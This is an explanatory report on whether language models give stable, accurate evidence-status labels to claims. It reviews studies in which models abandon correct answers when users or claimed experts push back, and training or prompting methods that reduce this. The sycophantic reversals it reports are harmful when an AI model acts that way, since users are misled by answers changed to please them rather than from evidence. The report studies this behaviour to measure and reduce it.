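A correlation can't exceed 1, so validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality test with a reliability of 0.40, whose validity can be at most 0.63.

The formula fits the worked example exactly. With "established" scored as 1 and "speculative" as 0, the first labels correlate with the claims' true status at 0.70. If the model then gives way at random 60% of the time, the final labels from two runs that start with the same first labels correlate at 0.23. The ceiling is √0.23, or 0.48, and the final labels' correlation with the truth falls to 0.70 × 0.48, or 0.34.

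Unreliability in the experts' grades lowers the maximum correlation further. In the study by Mustafa and colleagues, students' GRADE ratings of evidence had a reliability of 0.66. A model with a reliability of 0.40 could correlate with such ratings at no more than √(0.40 × 0.66), or 0.51, however good its true scores were.

Reliability also depends on which claims the researcher chooses. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard measure of consistency between checklist items was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.72%, Zhu moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality. The same applies to repeated labels. If most of the test claims are near the border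 between two labels, even a good model will look unreliable, so a reliability of 0.40 on such claims is no reason to distrust the model's labels on a more varied set.

### Steady labels that miss what matters

With perfect reliability, validity can be as high as 1, but it can also be anything lower. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly steady, whatever the temperature. The paper proves that invariance (how often a verdict survives harmless edits) does not limit sensitivity (how often it changes after important ones), because a judge could follow separate rules for the two kinds of edit. A model that calls every claim "high" has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, much like the simulated estimator that ignored the answer in the study by Xia and colleagues.

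Chen and colleagues also measured both properties in seven AI judges, which assessed whether a claim went further than its evidence allowed. A language model wrote the edits, but three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether the claim had become too strong. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the important ones. They detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "most", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

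Chen and colleagues used a cut-off to turn graded scores into verdicts, so a judge could lower its score slightly without changing its verdict. The result is still worrying for status labels, because a model that gives "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" the same label would do well on a paraphrase test that accidentally included such pairs.

Stability may also become a weaker sign of accuracy as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model repeats every time from errors that vary between attempts. In larger models, the varying errors were much rarer while the repeated ones were as common or more so, which means repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. All four types of error detection in the study worked poorly on repeated errors. However, different models often made different ones, so a second model's label may reveal a mistake that asking the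 first model again would miss.

### The same first answer, challenged in three ways

Whether giving way improves a model's answers is an empirical question, and Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, designed an experiment to answer it. They collected 1,989 yes-or-no questions, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. There were 890 on medicine, 299 on scientific claims and 800 on contracts. Five models answered each question once. Tang and Lin then reused that answer in three separate second rounds:

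- **Reflection.** The prompt asked the model to reconsider, with nobody disagreeing.
- **Anonymous dissent.** The prompt added that another assistant had given the opposite answer.
- **Expert dissent.** It also said that this assistant specialised in the field.

The dissenting assistant gave no reasons. Every branch began from the same answer, so differences between branches can't come from variation in a model's first answer.

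After expert dissent, all five models became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Rearranging Lee's break-even formula explains why. With only two possible answers, every reversed wrong answer becomes right. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, accuracy therefore rises only if

(share of wrong answers reversed) / (share of right answers reversed) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and then reverses a tenth of those 90, it loses nine right answers. To keep the same accuracy, it must also correct nine of its ten mistakes, which means reversing wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones.

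The table gives the results after expert dissent. Tang and Lin tested the last four models on only 250 questions, with different prompts, so those rows aren't directly comparable with the first five.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
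| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
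| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model reversed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but eight of the nine still lost accuracy. Mistral 7B corrected almost two-thirds of its mistakes and still became slightly less accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 is the only model above the threshold, but its ratio comes from just seven reversals, four of which were corrections.

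The models would also have done badly without the word "specialised". Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 16 points after anonymous dissent too. Compared with anonymous dissent, the expert label made GPT-4o-mini reverse 6.9 points more of its answers and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Mistral 7B reversed 5.0 points more with no clear loss of accuracy, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed 1.9 points fewer and became 2.4 points more accurate. The number of reversals is therefore a poor guide to lost accuracy.

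### Identical arguments from an expert and a stranger

The prompts in the main experiment also contained varying amounts of filler, so Tang and Lin ran a cleaner test of the expert label. The prompts in this test gave the same two-sentence argument and differed only in whether they attributed it to an anonymous assistant or a specialist. The expert label raised reversals by 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell by 4.8, 3.2 and 2.8 points, though only GPT-4o-mini's fall was statistically significant. In the four newer models, the label raised reversals by 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these increases was individually significant in an exact test, but the pooled estimate was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.3.

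These prompts didn't show the model its first answer as part of the conversation, so the test measures how much the source influences a decision more than how willing a model is to withdraw one. Some influence may be justified, as Tang and Lin acknowledge, but not much when the excerpt was supposed to settle the question and the argument was the same.

The arguments themselves lowered accuracy much more than the label did. After an expert's argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but gave up 27.7% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell 19.7 points from 91.8%. Its correction rate was 2.5 times the rate at which it gave up right answers, and it needed to be 11.2 times that rate to keep accuracy from falling.

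### Applying the rule to status labels

The threshold is harder to reach with three labels, because a model can replace one wrong label with another. If only half of its changes to wrong labels make them right, a model that starts at 90% accuracy has to change wrong labels at 18 times the rate of right ones to avoid becoming less accurate. In an earlier experiment by Aamir and Bin Adil, on open questions with many possible wrong answers, two small models switched away from 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, any model that starts above about 25% accuracy becomes less accurate.

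The threshold is lower for a model whose labels are less accurate, so pushback is riskiest for the models whose labels are most accurate. GPT-4 matched the experts on 47% of the climate statements, so it would need a ratio of only 0.9, counting just the changes that ended at the right level.

The rule also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which readers of a review shouldn't do. If a wrong "established" does *k* times as much harm as a wrong "speculative", and users challenge only "established" labels, the required ratio falls to *a* / [(1 − *a*)*k*]. In the worked example, 45 of the 55 "established" labels are right, so the model needs a ratio of 4.5 to keep its accuracy from falling. If a wrong "established" does three times as much harm as a wrong "speculative", the required ratio falls to 1.5.

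Accuracy can even fall while information rises. If the model in the example withdraws 9 right "established" labels and 8 wrong ones, its ratio is 4.0 and the number of correct labels falls from 85 to 84. But the information rises slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41 bits, because only 2 of the 38 remaining "established" labels are wrong.

### Whether a flip is a useful warning

One view is that a label that changes is worthless, because the model will give the same claim either label. Another is that the change is informative, because a label should change most easily where the model has the least support for it.

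Tang and Lin's ratio can help decide between these views, because it also measures how strongly a reversal suggests that the first answer was wrong. If a model reverses wrong answers 5.8 times as often as right ones, a reversal multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong by 5.8. After a reversal, the chance that the first answer was wrong rises from 12% to 45% for Mistral 7B, from 17% to 45% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 13% to 20% for GPT-4o-mini, and only from 15% to 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.

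For these models, then, a flip can be a good reason to check an answer but not to accept the new one. When Mistral 7B changed its answer, the first was still more likely to be right than the second. Under the break-even rule, revising helps only if a flip makes the first answer more likely wrong than right.

An answer that a model keeps after pushback can also become more credible. Mistral 7B was right on 95% of the answers it kept after expert dissent, compared with 88% of all its first answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were almost the same, at 86% and 85%. After anonymous dissent, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 22.0% of its right answers and 16.1% of its wrong ones, so a reversal was weak evidence that the first answer had been right.

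### Evidence that flips reflect uncertainty

Several experiments suggest that models change the answers they are least sure of. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged their correct answers with a coherent argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of these answers. The initial answers they abandoned were longer and contained more hedges than the ones they kept.

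Every first answer in that study was right, so it links hedging to flipping but can't show whether answers that flip are more likely to have been wrong in the first place. The topic of the question may also explain part of the link between hedging and flipping. Models gave up 20.9% of answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% on moral disputes, and answers about moral disputes probably contain more hedges. Nikeghbal and colleagues say the wording accompanies flipping but don't call it a cause.

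Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested MedGemma, a small model that reads medical images, for both error and instability. They asked it 861 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and measured its uncertainty with the entropy H(p) from the worked example, where p is the probability the model gave to "yes". They then reworded each question about five times and counted a flip if any version changed the answer.

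Entropy predicted the flips with an AUROC of 0.823 in a version of MedGemma that the researchers had trained to answer consistently. This means an answer that flipped had higher entropy than a stable one about 82% of the time. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. Both rates fell because an answer with a probability near 50% is more likely to be wrong, and a small change in that probability can flip it.

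But accuracy and stability were still different things. Before the extra training, the model was right on 78.7% of questions and flipped on 74%, so at least 71% of the answers that flipped were right, even if every wrong answer flipped. A flip this common is of little use as a warning. After the training, the model was right on 91.4% and flipped on 13%. A different model, before training, answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions, and Sadanandan and Behzadan consider such a model clinically unhelpful. Yet entropy predicted its flips even better, with an AUROC of 0.95.

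### When certain answers flip too

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found much less connection between confidence and flipping. They tested six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They then inserted the line "The answer is B" six times, where B was wrong, without saying who had written it. The models gave up 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Their initial confidence hardly predicted which answers would flip, with a median AUROC of 0.62. Even when a model had given its first answer a probability above 99%, it flipped 52% to 70% of the time.

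The models assigned their new, wrong answers an average probability of 0.92, so a reader who saw only the final answer and its confidence would have no reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer.

The strength of the push probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. A mild push that divides the odds of the first answer by 3 will flip only answers held with less than 75% probability. A push that divides them by 300 will flip nearly every answer held with less than 99.7%, so the flips reveal little about which answers were weak. Rewording a question is a mild push, and repeating a wrong answer six times is a strong one. In Tang and Lin's experiment, GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation, because it reversed wrong answers 2.8 times as often as right ones after reflection, 2.2 times after anonymous dissent and 1.7 times after expert dissent. Mistral 7B's ratio also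 fell at each step, but only slightly, from 6.2 to 6.1 to 5.8. The other three models showed no steady decline, so the explanation is incomplete.

A label that stays the same can also mislead, because models are less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities. They then gave it advice, which was sometimes blank, and asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Across all kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of the visible answers and 32.5% of the hidden ones. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. Asking a model to repeat a label in the same conversation is therefore a very weak check, and asking in a new session is better.

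### What the reader should do with a changed label

A label that flips can still be informative. If a model gives way at random, its label is close to worthless only when the reader can't see the first label, and even then it carries 0.09 bits of information in the worked example. A flip is a sign of weak support in some models under mild challenges, but not in others, such as Claude Sonnet 4 after anonymous dissent.

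"Weak support" is also ambiguous, because a flip can show how unsure a model is without showing how well supported the claim is. A flip from "established" to "contested" is therefore a reason to look up the evidence but can't replace it. None of these studies tested whether flips in status labels predict disagreement with experts.

A developer could use claims that experts have already labelled to test whether a change suggests the first label was wrong. For each kind of challenge, the developer would compare how often the model changes wrong labels and right ones, and publish the ratio. Without that figure, a reader who sees a label change after a fresh, neutral repeat of the question should check the claim. If the label changed only after a user objected without giving evidence, the first label is usually the better guide.

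## Making labels steadier without making them deaf to evidence

A developer who wants steadier labels has to check that the model abandons right labels less often when a user objects without reasons, and still corrects wrong labels as often when it sees good evidence. Nobody seems to have tried this with status labels yet, but researchers have tried it with ordinary questions.

### Training against pressure

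The August 2026 paper *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measured yielding and updating in two-turn conversations. A model first answered a question. If it was right, the user replied "I think the answer is..." with a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. Yielding is the share of these right answers that became wrong. If the first answer was wrong, the model got a short note supporting the right one. Updating is the share of these wrong answers that the model corrected. The questions came from four datasets, on common misconceptions, obscure facts, mathematics and true-or-false claims.

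These are the averages for four open models before any training:

| Model | Yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models abandoned correct answers without a reason more often than they corrected wrong answers when given a good one. All four models changed their answers less when the note began "I think". This is partly defensible, since a reference note is usually a better source than a user's unsupported claim.

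The researchers then trained each model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. One set of pairs favoured keeping a right answer under pressure, another favoured correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence, and a joint set combined them. Training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also worsened updating with at least one kind of note. The largest loss in updating was in Llama 3.1 8B on the true-or-false claims, where yielding fell by 32.9 points, while updating fell by 53.7 points with the reference note and 48.9 with the user's version. Training only on updating could increase yielding. On mathematics, it raised the same model's updating by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

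This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On obscure facts, training against pressure cut Llama 3.1 8B's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by about 10 points. Joint training also fixed the worst case, the true-or-false claims, where yielding fell by 26.4 points and updating rose slightly. But in 7 of the 16 combinations, joint training improved one measure and worsened another.

Some of the results look more like effects of crude training than a general rule about models. Qwen3 8B, which yielded least before training, yielded more on all four datasets after it was trained to resist pressure. After training meant only to improve updating, Llama 3.2 3B became 15.5 points worse at updating from reference notes on the true-or-false claims. No training set had more than 1,792 pairs.

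The results on true-or-false claims are also hard to interpret, because a model that reverses itself whenever anyone replies would score 100% for both yielding and updating. Llama 3.1 8B was close to that, scoring 91.2% for yielding and 79.9% for updating. Some of the updating it lost may not have been a response to the note. A test of status labels should include a control with an irrelevant note to measure how much.

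### Why yielding and updating move together

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link between resisting users and rejecting reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* looked for a cause by ranking each model's neurons twice, first by their estimated effect on the model's answer under pressure and then by their estimated effect when the model was given evidence. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 neurons appeared in both rankings, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance.

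They also measured the average change that each kind of message made to the model's internal state. The two changes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. The researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so both include anything a model does just because someone replied. If the same general reaction to a reply made up half of the squared size of each change, and the other halves had nothing in common, the cosine would still be 0.5.

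If the directions overlap, a developer can try to remove the overlap. With **y** as the yielding direction and **u** as the updating direction, the part of **y** that is independent of **u** is

**y** − [(**y** · **u**) / (**u** · **u**)] **u**

The researchers adjusted both directions in this way and pushed the models' internal activity along what remained. They counted a setting as successful if yielding did not rise and updating improved with both kinds of note. On the misconception questions, the number of successful settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small. In the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points, or about five answers in a test of 120 questions. Updating improved by three answers with one kind of note and by one answer with the other. The researchers call this work preliminary.

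Their models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Every note supported the right answer, so a model that always followed the notes would have had a perfect updating score. One of BASIL's training methods had a related side effect of making the model more responsive to third parties. Training of this kind could help with the pushback test if it included weak and misleading evidence as well as good evidence, but it isn't designed to stop labels changing with a claim's wording or author.

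### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Models often answer well when the prompt gives no hint of what the user thinks. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained a model on those answers. They asked the model a question and saved its answer. Then they added a cue that always suggested a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trained the model to give the saved answer anyway.

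A second version of the method trains the model's internal activity instead of its words. It reduces the average squared difference between the activity with and without the cue, measured over the ending that the two prompts share.

The table shows how often the models avoided the user's wrong answer on new questions:

| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on internal activity |
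|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without a cue changed by at most 2.5 points. The saved answers came from the model itself, and this mattered. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

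The training contains no examples in which the added text should change the answer. If the added text were "the journal has retracted the largest trial behind this claim", the same procedure would train the model to keep calling the claim established. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy tests measured resistance to wrong suggestions and accuracy on plain questions, so they don't show whether the models still accepted good corrections.

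Consistency training suits the paraphrase test best, because a developer can check that two wordings mean the same thing before training the model to label them alike. In the attribution test, it would suit changes in an author's nationality but generally not changes in a source's track record. For pushback, it would suit repeated objections better than new, informed ones. It can't correct a label that was wrong from the start, and would make the model repeat the mistake more reliably. Developers could reduce the risk of teaching the model to ignore real differences by including pairs that should get different labels, such as "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" when only the first is well supported.

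### Recording the evidence before the user replies

A tool can also protect a label without retraining the model. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had models write a private record before they saw the user's next message. The record listed the main claims in their work, their confidence in each from 0 to 1, and the evidence for it, such as a test the code had passed.

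The model then got the user's message, its record and a rule for using the record. If its confidence in a claim was at least 0.5, it responded to a vague objection by keeping the work and asking what was wrong. It responded to a specific objection by checking the point and making a change only if it found an error. If its confidence was below 0.5, it fixed the part the user had identified, or asked a question if the objection could refer to several uncertain claims.

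The timing of the record made a large difference. In one test, five Gemini models received mistaken criticism of 15 sound reports or calculations and valid criticism of 5 flawed ones. They spoiled the sound work in 41 of 75 trials without a record, 34 when they wrote the record after reading the criticism, and 9 when they wrote it before. When they wrote it before, they repaired the flawed work in 23 of 25 trials, compared with 24 without a record.

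A simple instruction may provide much of this benefit. In another run with four of the models, telling them to stand firm unless the user offered new evidence cut the number of spoiled drafts from 35 of 60 to 4, while the full record cut it to none.

The record can also make models less likely to accept corrections. On open-ended questions from SycEval, it roughly halved the share of right answers that each of the five models gave up. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected, fell for four of the five. These figures imply that every model corrected fewer of its mistakes, by 6 to 18 percentage points. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share corrected fell from about 64% to 46%. The record worked better on a set of difficult exam questions, where balanced accuracy rose by 6 to 7 points in the four models tested, though it was at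 most 3 points higher than with the instruction to stand firm.

For status labels, the record could list the label, the model's confidence in it and the studies behind it. This would help with the pushback test, but not much with the rewording and author tests, because the record would preserve any influence that the claim's wording or a famous author had on the first label. The record is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Bui found that models with nothing to check their work against often filled the evidence field with phrases such as "checked manually", and that a user's mistaken complaint sometimes entered a later record as a fact.

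### Computing the label from recorded evidence

A stricter approach takes the final choice of label away from the model. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record to accompany each AI answer, linking its claims to evidence. One option in the standard computes a label from scores in the record. A program applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

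| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
| Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
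| Uncertain | No other rule fits |

Declared confidence is the figure the model states, while grounded confidence comes from components in the record. Attributed mass is presumably the share of the answer that the record traces to sources. The rules use the amount of evidence to distinguish "speculative" from "contested", which a single confidence scale can't do.

Pushback can still change a label by lowering the model's declared confidence. Suppose a claim scores 0.50 for evidence, 0.60 for coherence, 0.80 for freshness and 0.50 for grounded confidence. If the model declares a confidence of 0.60, the label is "probable". If a user's objection lowers that to 0.40, the label becomes "uncertain", even though the evidence has not changed. A developer could prevent this by removing declared confidence from the rule or recording it before the user replies.

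Producing good scores is harder. Ozturk and Aydiner tested a measure of support based on shared words and found that it gave contradicted claims a higher average score (0.890) than supported ones (0.780). Changing a number or a date can make a claim false while leaving nearly all its words in place. The measure also almost always scored claims that the evidence contradicted above claims that the evidence didn't address, with an AUC of 0.008 against a required minimum of 0.65.

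A separate contradiction detector caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test, but did much worse on answers from a live system. Its main version flagged 33 of 59 answers with invented content and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones. These failures show how hard it is to automate the step on which the labels depend, but they don't show that the labels are wrong, because neither the word-overlap score nor the detector feeds into the labels, according to the authors' October review. Ozturk founded the company that develops the system and Aydiner advises it, so independent tests would be valuable. The paper proposes a test of label consistency but reports no results from it.

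Fixed rules could help with all three tests if the evidence scores stay the same. The rules don't directly use an author's name or a user's opinion. But a reworded claim may lead the system to retrieve different studies or score the same ones differently, and a prestigious source may get a higher score. The rules will also repeat any mistake in their inputs, as with answers rebuilt from a separate verdict.

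### What a reader can do now

For an important claim, a reader can ask for the label in a fresh session, where the model can't see earlier answers or objections. Bui describes a related method called Self-Blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model judges a question before seeing context that might bias it. The reader should leave out authors' names, institutions and any sign of their own opinion, but include the design, size and results of any relevant studies they have.

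The request should define "established", "contested" and "speculative", and could then read: "List the main studies for and against this claim. Label the claim established, contested or speculative, and say what new evidence would make the label firmer or weaker. Repeat the label on its own line at the end." The reader should check that the studies exist and found what the model reports.

The reader can reword the claim and make the same request in a second fresh session. If the two labels differ, the reader should go to the studies instead of picking the label they prefer. If the labels match, that is only mildly reassuring, because a model whose label varies between sessions can easily give the same one twice. If it gives "contested" 80% of the time and "speculative" 20%, four sessions will all agree only 41% of the time, so a few more sessions are worthwhile when a lot depends on the claim.

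The reader can also use the model's list of what would change its label. If, according to the list, a large comparison of several model families would settle the question, the reader can search for one. They can also describe such a study in a new session, marked as hypothetical if it is, and ask how the label would change. If the label stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the evidence. If the reader later disagrees with a label, they can check their objection against the list before sending it, to see whether it adds any evidence.
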